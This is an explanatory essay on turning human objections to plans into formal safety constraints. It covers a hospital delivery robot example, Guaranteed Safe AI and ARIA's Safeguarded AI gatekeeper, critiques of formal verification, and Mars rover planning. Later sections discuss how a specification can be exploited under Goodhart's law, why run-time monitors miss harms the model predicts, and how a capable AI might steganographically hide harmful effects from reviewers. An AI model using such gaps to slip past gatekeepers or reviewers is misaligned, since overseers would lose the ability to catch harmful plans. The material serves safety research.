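# Turning human objections to concrete plans into formal safety constraints

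## How an objection to a plan becomes a constraint

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with planners, programs that choose a course of action in advance. A planner takes a description of the present situation, a goal and a list of available actions, and returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions that should reach the goal. It uses only the information it is given, so its plan can meet every written condition and still look plainly wrong to a person who knows the setting. One remedy is to show people sample plans, ask what is wrong with the bad ones, and turn each answer into a formal condition on all later plans. Engineers have built versions of this procedure for rover scheduling and medical reporting, and some researchers propose it as a way to keep advanced AI systems safe.

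A list of requirements drawn up at the start leaves things out, mostly because people don't know their conditions yet. They often discover what they would accept only when they see concrete options, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*.

### Plans, world models and constraints

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple example in which two robots move two pallets among six locations in a warehouse. In one line of the plan, a robot named Tom drives from shelf 5 to shelf 6, starting at time 0 and taking 3 units of time. About eleven similar lines complete the plan.

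A reviewer can't judge a plan without knowing what its actions would cause, so the system has a world model, which predicts what would happen if the plan were carried out. In the warehouse, the model consists of a table of travel times and a statement of what each action requires and changes. For a hospital or a power grid, it would be far larger. The world model also limits what anyone can forbid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, requires the model to be detailed enough to express whatever the safety conditions mention. For example, a planner can't apply a condition about sleeping patients if its model doesn't include patients.

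A constraint is a condition, stated precisely enough for a machine to check, that every permitted plan must meet. Krarup and colleagues define it as a predicate over plans, a test that returns true or false for any plan. The specification is the set of all constraints in force at a given time.

### The refinement loop

With these parts in place, the procedure runs as a cycle:

1. The planner produces one or more plans that satisfy the current specification.
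2. The system shows them to a reviewer, together with the outcomes that the world model predicts.
3. The reviewer accepts a plan or objects to it. An objection is a judgment that one particular plan or outcome is unacceptable, and it may come with a reason or without one.
4. Somebody asks for the reason.
5. An engineer, or a program that translates ordinary language, writes a constraint that the rejected plan violates and adds it to the specification.
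6. The planner plans again, and the reviewer looks at the result.

Published systems divide the cycle differently. Krarup and colleagues use four stages: the user asks why the plan does one thing rather than another, and the system derives a constraint from the question, uses it to build a restricted planning problem, and solves that problem to get a new plan. In *U-Define* (2026), a tool that plans with language models, users can revise their constraints after seeing the plans, and the system translates and checks them again.

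Step 5 requires only that the new constraint block the plan that drew the objection, and many different constraints would do that.

### A delivery robot at 3 a.m.

Hospitals already use service robots to carry medicine, food, blood samples and bed linen, according to *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* (Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp et al., 2024), a review of research on hospital robots. Suppose a robot has to deliver clean sheets to the operating theatres. Its plan is to leave the linen store at 2:50 a.m., take the east lift, cross Ward 4, where twelve patients are asleep, and arrive by 3:05. The night nurse rejects the plan and, when asked why, says it will wake people.

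She has grounds for saying so. For *Night nursing*, Nilsson, Campbell and Pilhammar Andersson (2008) interviewed twenty night staff at a Swedish university hospital, who described wards so quiet that an ordinary conversation in the corridor could disturb the patients. Some staff wrapped hand towels round the door handles to muffle them. *Recent Evidence on Factors and Potential Interventions Affecting Patient Sleep*, a review of studies from 2022 to 2026, identifies noise as the most prominent environmental cause of disturbed sleep on general wards and in intensive care.

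An engineer now has to write something down. Here are three candidates, each of which blocks the 3 a.m. plan.

| Constraint | A later plan it wrongly admits | A later plan it wrongly forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Ban this route: no trip from the linen store to the theatres may pass through Ward 4 | The robot crosses Ward 5 at 3 a.m., where the patients are just as fast asleep | The robot takes the old route at 2 p.m., when everybody is awake |
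| Ban the ward at night: no robot may be inside Ward 4 between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. | The robot stops outside the ward door and beeps until somebody opens it | The robot brings blood to a patient who is haemorrhaging on Ward 4 |
| Cap the noise: no plan may put more than 40 decibels at the bed of a sleeping patient | The robot waits outside the door again, with a beep that reaches the beds at 38 decibels and goes on for ten minutes | The same urgent blood, on a robot whose motor reaches 45 decibels |

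The noise cap is the closest of the three to what the nurse said, but it still allows the beeping. *Noise in the Intensive Care Unit*, a review of the clinical research, reports that how disturbing a sound is depends on its character as well as its loudness.

How much the blood delivery matters depends on what the robots are used for. *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a systematic review, describes a hospital delivery robot that carried most medications but not those meant for immediate administration. A night ban on robots does little harm where people carry everything urgent anyway, but where robots make urgent deliveries, a patient could die. The ban could include an exception for urgent deliveries, but somebody would have to define "urgent" in terms that the planner can check and decide who may apply the label.

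### Two kinds of error, and why the loop finds only one

The table's two columns have a simple description in terms of sets. Take all the plans that the robot could carry out, and call the specification C. The admitted set, S(C), contains every one of those plans that satisfies C. The acceptable set, A, contains every one that the reviewer would accept if she saw it. (The notation is that of Zhang and colleagues, who study travel and shopping planners.) Then:

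- A false admission is a plan in S(C) but not in A. It satisfies the specification, and the reviewer would reject it.
- A false exclusion is a plan in A but not in S(C). The specification forbids it, and the reviewer would accept it.

A perfect specification would make the two sets identical. Treating A as fixed is a simplification, because the nurse might judge the same plan differently on a worse night. Zhang and colleagues fix A by simulating the user, and they concede that real people may form or change their preferences as they look at the options.

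Even with A fixed, the loop reveals only one of the two errors. The planner searches only inside S(C), so any plan that reaches the nurse already satisfies the specification. If she accepts the plan, it belongs to both sets, and if she objects, it is a false admission. The blood delivery that the night ban forbids lies outside S(C), so the planner never proposes it and the nurse never has a chance to say she would have allowed it.

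Further rounds don't help. Suppose the nurse's next objection produces a new constraint, φ. The new admitted set is the old one minus every plan that fails φ:

S(C and φ) = {p in S(C) : φ(p) is true}

If the loop only adds constraints, it can only take plans out of S(C). Each round can therefore remove false admissions without creating new ones, but it can also create false exclusions, which later rounds never remove. In the extreme case, the specification forbids every plan and draws no objections because there are no plans to object to.

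*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives this asymmetry a formal basis. A learner tries to identify an unknown set by questioning an all-knowing source. A subset query asks whether the learner's guess lies entirely inside the unknown set; if it doesn't, the source returns an item that the guess wrongly includes. A superset query asks whether the guess covers the whole unknown set; if it doesn't, the source returns an item that the guess wrongly leaves out. If S(C) is the guess and A is the unknown set, showing the nurse permitted plans is an attempt at a subset query. It is a weak attempt because her acceptance of forty plans covers only those forty, while a yes from Angluin's source means that the guess contains no wrong item at all.

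Learning theorists study the same one-sided feedback under the name "apple tasting". In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) describe a customer at a fruit stall who can find out whether an apple is good only by eating it, and a company that interviews some applicants to learn which features of an application are worth looking for. The problem is that in many such tasks, according to *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024), the learner throws away the items it judges to be bad, so nobody can later verify that they were.

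People can still discover false exclusions in ways that the basic loop doesn't include. A surgeon waiting for blood may call to ask where it is, or the planner may fail to find any plan. A system can also show reviewers some plans that the specification forbids, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

### From the nurse's judgment to the machine's text

Errors of both kinds can enter at three different places between the nurse's refusal and the finished constraint, and they call for different repairs.

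A stated reason may not capture everything behind an objection. The nurse refused the plan before anyone asked her why, and "it will wake people" may be her whole objection or just the part that came to mind. Staff told Nilsson and colleagues that patients who walk to the lavatory without trouble by day can become disoriented at night, wander and fall. A nurse influenced by that knowledge might dislike any machine standing in a dark corridor. If so, a noise cap would still allow a silent robot to park where somebody could trip over it. People can also be sincerely wrong about causes. *Causes and Effects of Postoperative Sleep Disorders and Treatment Strategies* reports that hospital patients rate staff conversation as more disruptive than alarms, although sleep recordings show otherwise. The parallel is loose, because those patients were assessing their own sleep and the nurse was assessing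 a plan, but it suggests some caution about taking a stated reason as the real one.

Suppose that noise really was the reason. It applies to one robot on one ward on one night, and a rule has to cover more than that. Someone must decide whether the rule extends to every ward, or to human porters with squeaking trolleys. Mutlu and Forlizzi observed a delivery robot in two hospital units. According to the scoping review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, the robot was hardly tolerated on the acute internal medicine ward, while its acceptance and its fit with the work differed in the obstetrics unit. A rule drawn from one unit's complaints could easily be wrong for the other. Krarup and colleagues don't turn the reason into a general rule. They add restrictions for the planning problem at hand, and warn that the restricted model may not yield a satisfactory plan from a different starting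 state or for a different goal. A safety specification does need general rules, because its constraints must hold for plans that nobody has seen yet.

The remaining step is to turn the rule into formal text. Any nurse could apply "no loud noise near sleeping patients", but a machine needs a decibel limit, a place to measure the noise and a way to tell whether a patient is asleep. Papers disagree on the limit given by the World Health Organization, which seems the natural authority. *Noise in the Intensive Care Unit* gives the organization's night-time maximum as 40 decibels. *Causes and Effects of Postoperative Sleep Disorders and Treatment Strategies* gives its limits as 45 decibels by day and 35 at night, figures that the intensive care review attributes to the US Environmental Protection Agency. It also matters whether the limit is a maximum or an average, since a lift door that bangs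 once hardly changes the average for the night.

The constraint must also specify whether the cap applies to all the sound at the bedside or only to the robot's. Most intensive care units run at between 55 and 60 decibels, according to the same review of sleep disorders. A 40-decibel cap on the total would therefore forbid every plan that brings a robot near an intensive care bed, even a silent robot, while a cap on the robot's own sound would not. The planner may also have no way to represent sleep, since its world model probably records little more than which beds are occupied and what time it is. Krarup and colleagues require the user and the planner to share a vocabulary for this reason. The constraint may therefore be written as "occupied bed, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.", which includes patients who are awake at night and leaves out those who sleep in the afternoon. If the engineer writes it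 in temporal logic, a notation for conditions on the order and timing of events, the nurse may not be able to tell that it uses fixed hours in place of sleep.

### Judgments without rules

Careful drafting can narrow these gaps, but some of what the nurse knows may never reach the drafting stage. Some judgments are tacit, meaning that a person can make them reliably about cases but cannot fully state them as a rule. When Nilsson and colleagues asked one nurse whether patients look different in dim light, the nurse answered "definitely" but had trouble explaining. The nurse described listening for changes in breathing, perhaps missing a change of colour, and feeling for something else, then settled on "there are other senses". The interview doesn't establish that these judgments are reliable, but the hospital relies on them because at night the registered nurse is usually the only person who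 assesses a patient's condition and decides whether to call a doctor.

A judgment of this sort can have an effect as long as the nurse sees each plan before the robot moves. She then has an informal veto, meaning she can refuse a plan because it looks wrong, without citing a rule it breaks. Krarup and colleagues preserve this veto, since their process can end with the user rejecting every plan the planner has offered. A system that carries out any plan satisfying the specification gives the nurse no chance to use the veto.

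The natural time to stop collecting objections is at saturation, when newly shown plans no longer draw new ones. The term comes from qualitative research, where it has much the same meaning. When Rasmussen and colleagues reviewed forty studies of robots in hospitals, they noticed that after a certain point, further articles supported the themes they had already found but added nothing to them.

Three questions therefore apply to any loop of this kind, whether the reviewer is a nurse, a rover scientist or a judge:

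1. Does the constraint capture the judgment behind the objection, or only block the plan that prompted it?
2. Do the objections run out, and if they do, why?
3. What happens to the reviewer's power to refuse a plan without having a rule for it?

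## Safeguarded AI: moving human judgment from plans to the specification

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of designs in which an AI system's output takes effect only after a program has checked it against a formal safety specification. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen co-authors proposed it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because testing can miss serious failures. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. In a hospital that worked this way, the night nurse would help write the specification, and the program, rather than the nurse, would approve or reject each of the delivery robot's plans.

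### What the program proves

The program, called the verifier, needs a world model and a safety specification. The world model uses probabilities where the modellers have good statistics, such as how often a lift breaks down, and can list the possibilities without weighting them where they have none. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using unweighted possibilities for human behaviour, since a model of people that is both accurate and readable may be impossible. A patient on Ward 4 might stay asleep, sit up or walk into the corridor, and a plan would pass only if it met the specification in all three cases.

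The specification often sets an upper limit on a probability. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of the chance that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For the robot, the limit might be a one-in-a-thousand chance per trip of waking a patient who would otherwise have slept. A specification can also rank its rules. The co-authored paper describes a ranked rulebook for self-driving cars, and a hospital could use one to rank delivering urgent blood above keeping a ward quiet.

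The verifier checks the output against both and produces a certificate. The weaker verifiers in the paper's ranking only run tests, while the strongest give a sound bound, meaning the true probability of failure is no higher than the stated figure. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof, so nobody has to read it.

All of this holds relative to the world model, and the paper works through a simple case. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that the verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps. Then the probability that the policy meets the specification in the real world is at least

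(1 − ε)^n

With ε at 0.001, that comes to about 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. Guarantees over many steps are weak unless the model is extremely good. One remedy in the paper is to deploy a system for a fixed period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

The formula allows for errors in the world model but has no term for errors in the specification. If no condition covers beeping outside the ward door, a robot that beeps there all night can still have a valid certificate.

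### What people still decide

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks ways of specifying safety from level 0, which has no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything that humans might want in every context. Level 1 uses a pool of human judges who rely on their intuitions. Level 3 uses hand-written rules for a few easily formalised properties, and level 6 uses hand-written rules for comprehensive safety. The ranking is based on how much safety each approach would give if it succeeded, so it doesn't show whether a particular rule about sleeping patients would work better in practice than a nurse's judgment.

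In this design, experts still audit the world model, and collective deliberation should ideally set the acceptable level of risk. The world model could also include a prediction of the nurse's judgment, since the paper allows a specification to refer to how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. The system would then act on that prediction, which is likely to be least reliable for plans unlike any she has judged.

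Dalrymple had already argued for taking the judgment of individual cases away from people. Writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he favored a formal specification over having people judge outcomes directly, because informal judgment is "buggy and inconsistent". He argued that people disagree with each other and with themselves, and that they judge equivalent scenarios differently. He thinks they are even worse at judging plans than outcomes. He also credits laws, which he describes as increasingly formal bright lines, with much of the historical reduction in bad things.

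He concedes that people are poor at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long, which matters if they have to approve the specification. He hopes the best formal descriptions will be compact, and he points to Google, where he says at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines of code. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because programmers find many mistakes by running the code and watching it fail, whereas a specification that permits too much produces no error message.

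### Specifying catastrophe instead of human values

Dalrymple argues more broadly that a safety specification doesn't have to capture human values. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. An AI system that met this specification would give humanity more time.

The assumption behind this is his "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). As davidad states it, the hypothesis is about features of trajectories, a trajectory being a course of events in the world model. Each feature is a number whose best value is 0. He supposes that a set of features exists for which all of the following hold:

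- People can understand the features.
- We can be reasonably confident that if all of them are near 0, existential safety is highly probable.
- Keeping them at 0 is feasible, with high probability, using technology that science can reach.

Existential safety means that humanity avoids extinction and comparable disasters. For this, the admitted set S(C) must not be empty and must contain almost no catastrophic plans. S(C) doesn't have to match A, the set of plans a reviewer would accept, so the specification may forbid any number of harmless plans.

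His leading candidate for the features is boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. In a comment on *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, he called this approach his "current best hope for deontic sufficiency". The approach would need little ethics, according to a passage quoted in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*. A rule against crossing boundaries would cover deaths from violence and pandemics but not deaths from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. The same essay expresses doubt that any finite list of duties would ensure existential safety.

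The cancer example illustrates how much the hypothesis deliberately leaves out. *Safety First* presents the hypothesis as separating two goals, avoiding terrible outcomes and getting everything we want. The nurse's objection belongs to neither, because waking a ward full of patients is bad but not catastrophic. A hospital would need a second, more ordinary specification, which the hypothesis doesn't help to write.

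Somebody also has to find the features. davidad assigns part of this work to "elicitors", AI services that help people express their wishes in the formal language of the world model. Some elicitors would search for false admissions, which are trajectories that satisfy the current specification but that people would strongly disapprove of. This would give the refinement loop better examples than an ordinary planner does, since the planner shows the reviewer whatever plan it was going to use anyway.

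Dalrymple expects that if one of his hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment, and his plan will fail without causing a catastrophe. That seems right if the specification forbids too much, because the planner will find nothing it is allowed to do. It is much less clear if the specification permits too much, because the planner will satisfy it easily and the only warning will come from a person who notices something wrong with a trajectory.

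### Reviewing work in ARIA's original programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, took up the idea in a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. The programme was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that models the consequences of another system's actions and keeps that system within agreed limits.

Dalrymple wrote that people would use the programme's software to state their goals, audit and edit scientific models, and review both the proven guarantees and sample trajectories. They would also try to provoke failures, write new safety specifications when the old ones were inadequate, and watch incoming data for signs that the world model was wrong. In a separate strand, diverse groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks and decide whether to go ahead with each new deployment.

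Checking sample trajectories comes closest to what the nurse does. Her objection would lead to a new specification, but the thesis describes no step at which she could stop a single plan in operation. The informal veto remains mainly in the decision to deploy, since the thesis doesn't require the group to cite a broken rule when it refuses. That veto applies to the whole system, and the group has to use it before most of the plans exist.

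Sampling also has a weakness that Dalrymple identifies in red-teaming, where skilled users try to provoke unsafe behaviour. Red-teamers can't try everything, and they learn little about what lies outside their tests. A proof avoids this problem when establishing that the specification is satisfied, because it covers every trajectory in the model. But reviewers still have to judge whether satisfying the specification is good enough, and they have to do so from the trajectories they happen to see. Run-time monitoring doesn't fill this gap, because a monitor raises an alarm when events depart from the model's predictions, so it won't flag a robot's beeping if the model predicted it.

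### The critics and Ammann's replies

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original paper, collects the main objections and answers them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She quotes at length from Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which argues that any proof will be about a severely simplified picture of the world. For example, the Perseverance lander's engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land safely on Mars. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with proving theorems, but he thinks many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification.

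Tom Dietterich, whom Ammann also quotes, objects that nobody can prove safety in an open world because the proof would depend on a perfect measure of the modellers' own ignorance, which he considers impossible. A world model can include a margin for surprises, but somebody has to decide how wide to make it without having thought of the surprises that matter most.

Another objection on her list is that the formal specification will differ from what people meant by safety, and a capable system will exploit the difference. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes much of this. A measurable proxy for harm may match people's judgments well in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimises against it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. A planner barred from one harmful plan may also switch to the nearest harmful plan that the rules still allow.

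Ammann proposes reducing how much of people's intent the text has to capture, though she doesn't claim that this closes the gap between the two. Engineers can list the states that a system must never enter, and define its task separately. This gives a reach-avoid problem, in which the system has to reach a set of goal states G without passing through a set of forbidden states U. U can be larger than necessary. For instance, to guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and she accepts that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

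Forbidden states suit some objections better than others. During its ten-minute wait outside the ward, the beeping robot is always in a state that the 40-decibel cap allows, but the nurse would object to the repetition. An engineer could add a timer to the model and forbid the state "has been beeping for two minutes", but somebody would have to think of beeping first.

For some systems, Ammann would verify recoverability instead of safety. In the black-box simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs the system while a more conservative one stands by as a backup. The verifier checks whether the backup could still return the system to safety from about two steps ahead. If so, the advanced controller stays in control; otherwise, the backup takes over at the next step. This also answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees will hold only over short periods, because the proofs only need to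 cover short periods.

This is a good reply where a safe state is easy to define. For the robot, that state could be "parked and silent in its charging bay". But the robot can always return to its bay, even after waking twelve people on a trip. To prevent such a trip, the engineer has to define waking patients as unsafe, which brings back the original drafting problem.

Ammann's remaining defence is that people with different interests can inspect an explicit specification. She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, a method of training language models on written principles whose effect on behaviour is hard to trace. She grants that openness to inspection doesn't close the gap by itself. Its value also depends on readers noticing what a formal rule permits as well as what it forbids.

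### Whether counterexamples help

The most important reply for the refinement loop is that narrow AI systems could search for holes in the specification. They would generate surprising implications or counterexamples, and people would then correct the specification. Ammann suggests choosing these outputs by how much they are likely to surprise a human.

This could work well in the hospital. A generator searches for trajectories that satisfy the noise cap but that a nurse would probably dislike, and it finds one in which the robot beeps at the door. She may never have thought of this problem, but she recognises it as soon as she sees it. The method suits tacit judgment because she doesn't need to state a rule.

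Examples can also expose false exclusions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that AI systems could generate cases where two candidate specifications differ. For example, a ban on robots at night would stop a quiet robot from delivering urgent blood, while a cap on robot noise would allow the trip. If the system shows the nurse this case, which the basic loop would never have shown her, she can reject the ban.

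This works only if the reviewer recognises the harm. Suppose a plan releases a chemical that is toxic to humans. If the world model includes toxicity and the specification limits it, the verifier rejects the plan without anyone's help. If the model leaves toxicity out, the chemical looks like a harmless liquid in the trajectory, and neither the generator nor the reviewer has any reason to object. The reviewer contributes most when the model predicts an event, such as the beeping, that she knows is bad but nobody has yet written into the specification. She probably contributes less when the harm comes from a new toxin or from a slow change whose effects appear after the trajectory ends.

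Choosing examples by predicted surprise narrows the search further, because a harmful plan that looks routine to people will get a low score and they may never see it.

A capable AI system might produce such plans deliberately. Ammann discusses steganography, which means hiding harmful effects in an output that looks innocent. Instead of relying on reviewers to catch it, she would require a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that answer or decline, which limits its influence to one bit of information. Most planning problems have many acceptable solutions, and for those she would limit how much information the AI's choice among them can carry.

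### Comments under the post

Some of the sharpest criticism of Ammann's post comes from a commenter who attended the workshop that drafted the original paper and was offered co-authorship. The commenter complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about AI in general when arguing that it is important. The commenter called the approach "vaporware" and added that run-time monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. That last point seems too strong, since a guarantee that holds only relative to a model gives people a reason to check the model. Another commenter thought "vaporware" was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several funded projects were under way.

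The complaint about scope is stronger. Ammann excludes chatbots and problems that depend on the actions of individual people, and recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems. One commenter asked how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than N bits and limiting the system's use accordingly, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. The system's response time could also leak information.

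Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, described a different way to use human judgment, in this case for DNA synthesis machines. A biosafety board would approve individual sequences, and the gatekeeper would let the machine make only those. Since the gatekeeper only checks whether a sequence is on the approved list, the board wouldn't have to turn its reasons into a rule, and its members could refuse a sequence because it looked wrong. This restriction could suit a laboratory that reuses known sequences, but a delivery robot that meets different circumstances every night would rarely be allowed to make a delivery.

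### The programme changes direction

In November 2025 Dalrymple abandoned a large part of the original programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) records that he stopped the selection of a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities he wanted the team to develop would soon arrive anyway. His new candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect critical infrastructure.

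According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's web page for the programme, Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director, and ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. ARIA put £22m into eight cybersecurity projects. In the second version of the programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* and published in May 2026, Ammann reports that £18m has moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and verification. She also thinks timely international consensus on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, and directs the programme towards making society more resilient.

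Software is in some ways easier to specify. When an AI system translates a program into another programming language, the original program largely defines what a correct translation must do, but no such text defines a quiet night on a ward. The cybersecurity projects may therefore reveal a lot about proving that software meets a specification, but rather little about whether a specification can express a judgment like the nurse's.

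The new thesis nevertheless gives human review a central place. As proof search grows, Ammann writes, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people need to audit these carefully. The programme's work on human-AI interaction, which ARIA has fully funded, therefore includes helping people articulate requirements when their knowledge is tacit or partial, and auditing specifications with edge cases and counterexamples. She presents both as capabilities she would like to see developed and reports no results so far.

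Neither the thesis nor the programme page reports a trial in which reviewers object to trajectories, somebody revises the specification, and researchers measure whether the reviewers prefer the next trajectories. The closest work ARIA describes is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. Interviews are a reasonable way to collect requirements that people can already state, but the team would also have to show people plans to find the requirements they can't state.

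## Mars rover scheduling and planners that compile objections into constraints

NASA's Mars rovers gave planning researchers an early example of requirements that people can't state until they see some options. During the first year after Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004, scientists and engineers met every Martian night to decide what a rover would do the next day. David Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, uses these meetings to argue that planning begins before people have fully defined their goals and preferences. If he is right, a planner that needs a finished list of goals can't help people define them, which is the hardest part.

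### What the rover scientists couldn't say in advance

The meetings brought together planetary geologists, atmospheric scientists and biologists, along with engineers who knew the rover's instruments, arm, power system and communications. Together they wanted to do more than the available time, energy and data storage allowed.

Some of the scientists' requirements were easy to state. A camera needs good light, and an infrared spectrometer has to be cold and in the dark. But according to Smith, the scientists started without a clear idea of what the rover could achieve, what their goals should be, or how much one goal was worth compared with another. They worked these things out by proposing options and examining them.

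The mission used its scheduling tool, MAPGEN, only after that. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues describe it in *MAPGEN* as an existing plan editor joined to software that reasons about constraints. A specialist called a Tactical Activity Planner took the goals the scientists had agreed on and placed activities on timelines. MAPGEN filled in the details and enforced the constraints. If the specialist then removed or reordered activities, MAPGEN flagged any constraint the change violated. SpaceNews reported that the specialist could revise a plan many times in this way.

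So MAPGEN supported a refinement loop between the software and the specialist, but the scientists did their own refining beforehand, without a planner. Smith considers the approach quite successful but complains that it covers only a small part of the problem. Bresina (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, reports that lessons from the approach influenced the planning system for the next rover mission.

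Smith wanted scientists to see draft plans much earlier and react to parts of them. They might ask the planner to keep activities A, B and C, but to do A before 4 p.m. and B before C. Or they might rule out doing both D and E unless energy is left over after all the other primary goals. He doubted that asking for such preferences directly would work. The questions would annoy the scientists, the answers would converge slowly, and the scientists might not be aware of some of their preferences.

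Smith argues from experience rather than from an experiment, and describes the kinds of preference that emerged but doesn't document a particular meeting in which a scientist discovered one by looking at a plan. The argument is still plausible, because the value of a second rock measurement depends on what the rover would have to give up for it, which nobody knows without something like a plan.

### Turning a question into a restriction

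Smith later joined Krarup and colleagues in building a system that handles reactions of this kind. To find out what people ask, they first had 15 participants look at plans for three scenarios. The participants asked 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. Seven templates covered 151 of the 168.

| Question about the plan | Times asked | Restriction that the system adds |
|---|---|---|
| Why does it include action A? | 75 | A must not occur |
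| Why does it use A at this point instead of B? | 35 | B replaces A at this point |
| Why does it leave out A? | 17 | A must occur |
| Why does A come before B, or after it? | 10 | The order must be the other way round |
| Why does A happen outside a certain time window? | 6 | A may happen only inside the window |
| Why does A happen at this time, and not earlier or later? | 6 | A must happen earlier or later by at least a stated amount |
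| Why doesn't A happen inside a certain time window? | 2 | A must happen inside the window at least once |

People may ask such questions out of curiosity rather than to object. The system handles both cases the same way, on the assumption that anyone who asks "why A?" has an alternative in mind and wants to see it. The user chooses a template from the interface and fills in the action, so the program never has to interpret a sentence.

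The program then compiles the restriction into the planning problem by rewriting the problem so that an ordinary planner can't break the restriction. In the warehouse example, the robot Tom prepares two shelves and then drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2 for no obvious reason. If the user asks why, the program adds a fact, "Tom has not made this drive", which is true at the start, and makes it part of the goal. It also changes the drive action to make that fact false, so any plan that includes the drive fails to reach the goal.

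The planner solves the new problem and returns a plan that takes 23.5 units of time instead of 20. Without the drive, Tom stays at shelf 1 and blocks the other robot, Jerry, so Tom has to deliver the second pallet itself. A user who sees that the drive had a purpose will probably withdraw the objection.

In other cases the objection improves the plan. When Krarup and colleagues added randomly generated restrictions to standard test problems, one restriction shortened a plan of 256 units by about 85. A restriction can steer a planner towards a better plan that was already possible but that the planner had missed.

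The formal definition is short. Let Π be the planning model and φ a set of constraints. Π × φ is the restricted model, whose plans are all plans for Π that also satisfy φ. C stands for what the planner can manage with its time and memory, so C(Π) is the plan it finds for Π, if it finds one. In round i:

Πᵢ = Π × φᵢ

πᵢ = C(Πᵢ)

The process starts with an empty set of constraints, φ₀. After seeing the plan πᵢ, the user either stops or asks a question, which produces the constraints φᵢ₊₁ for the next round.

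The new set doesn't have to include the old one. The user can return to any earlier model and try something else from there, so this loop can undo a restriction, unlike a loop that only adds constraints. For Tom's drive, the user can drop the ban and accept the original plan.

### Two rounds in the warehouse

In the original plan, Jerry unloads pallet 1 at shelf 6 at time 11, then fetches pallet 2 and unloads it at shelf 1 at time 18.5. Krarup and colleagues imagine a user who wonders why Jerry doesn't deliver the pallets in the opposite order.

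The user picks the ordering template and requires Jerry to unload pallet 2 before he unloads pallet 1. The planner returns a plan that takes 27.5 units, in which Jerry now delivers pallet 2 at time 23 and Tom delivers pallet 1. Jerry never unloads pallet 1, so the plan contains only one of the two actions that the user wanted to reorder.

The user might now ask why pallet 2 arrives so late, when Jerry unloaded the other pallet at 11. For the second round, the user goes back to the original model and asks why Jerry unloads pallet 2 outside the window from 11 to 13. The program allows that action only inside the window, so the planner has Tom deliver pallet 2 instead, at time 19. This plan satisfies the rule because Jerry never unloads pallet 2.

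This plan satisfies the restriction but doesn't give the user what they were asking for. If the user then requires Jerry to unload the pallet inside the window, no plan exists. That result is useful, but reaching it took two attempts to formalise one simple wish.

In another example from Krarup and colleagues, a user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4. The planner adds that action near the beginning, where it achieves nothing, and leaves the rest of the plan much the same. They also offer a stronger restriction, which requires the action to contribute to a goal through a chain of effects. The planner then has Tom put pallet 1 down on shelf 4, pick it straight up again and carry it to its destination. This satisfies the restriction because Tom had to set up the shelf before he could put the pallet on it. The plan takes 29 units, and would still work without the set-up, the unloading and the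 reloading.

The user chose an exact template, the program compiled it correctly, and the planner satisfied the resulting constraint. The user probably wanted shelf 4 to be useful, but two increasingly careful restrictions failed to capture that. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a planner might search for a plan with no redundant group of actions, which would require repeated replanning.

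### What a template can't express

The seven templates cover actions, their order and their times, but not people's reasons for disliking an action. The night nurse could use one to ban the delivery robot's trip through Ward 4, either entirely or between certain hours, but not to limit noise. Smith's example about leftover energy doesn't fit either, since no template covers resources.

Krarup and colleagues partly address this by arguing that, for any valid plan, some sequence of restrictions leaves that plan as the only one allowed. Someone who thinks a pallet took too long to arrive can therefore keep tightening the times until the delivery looks reasonable, even though no template covers the gap between two actions. They don't have to define "too long" in advance, so the method suits tacit judgment quite well.

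But the result is a set of times for one delivery, and it gives the planner no information about how long the next one may take.

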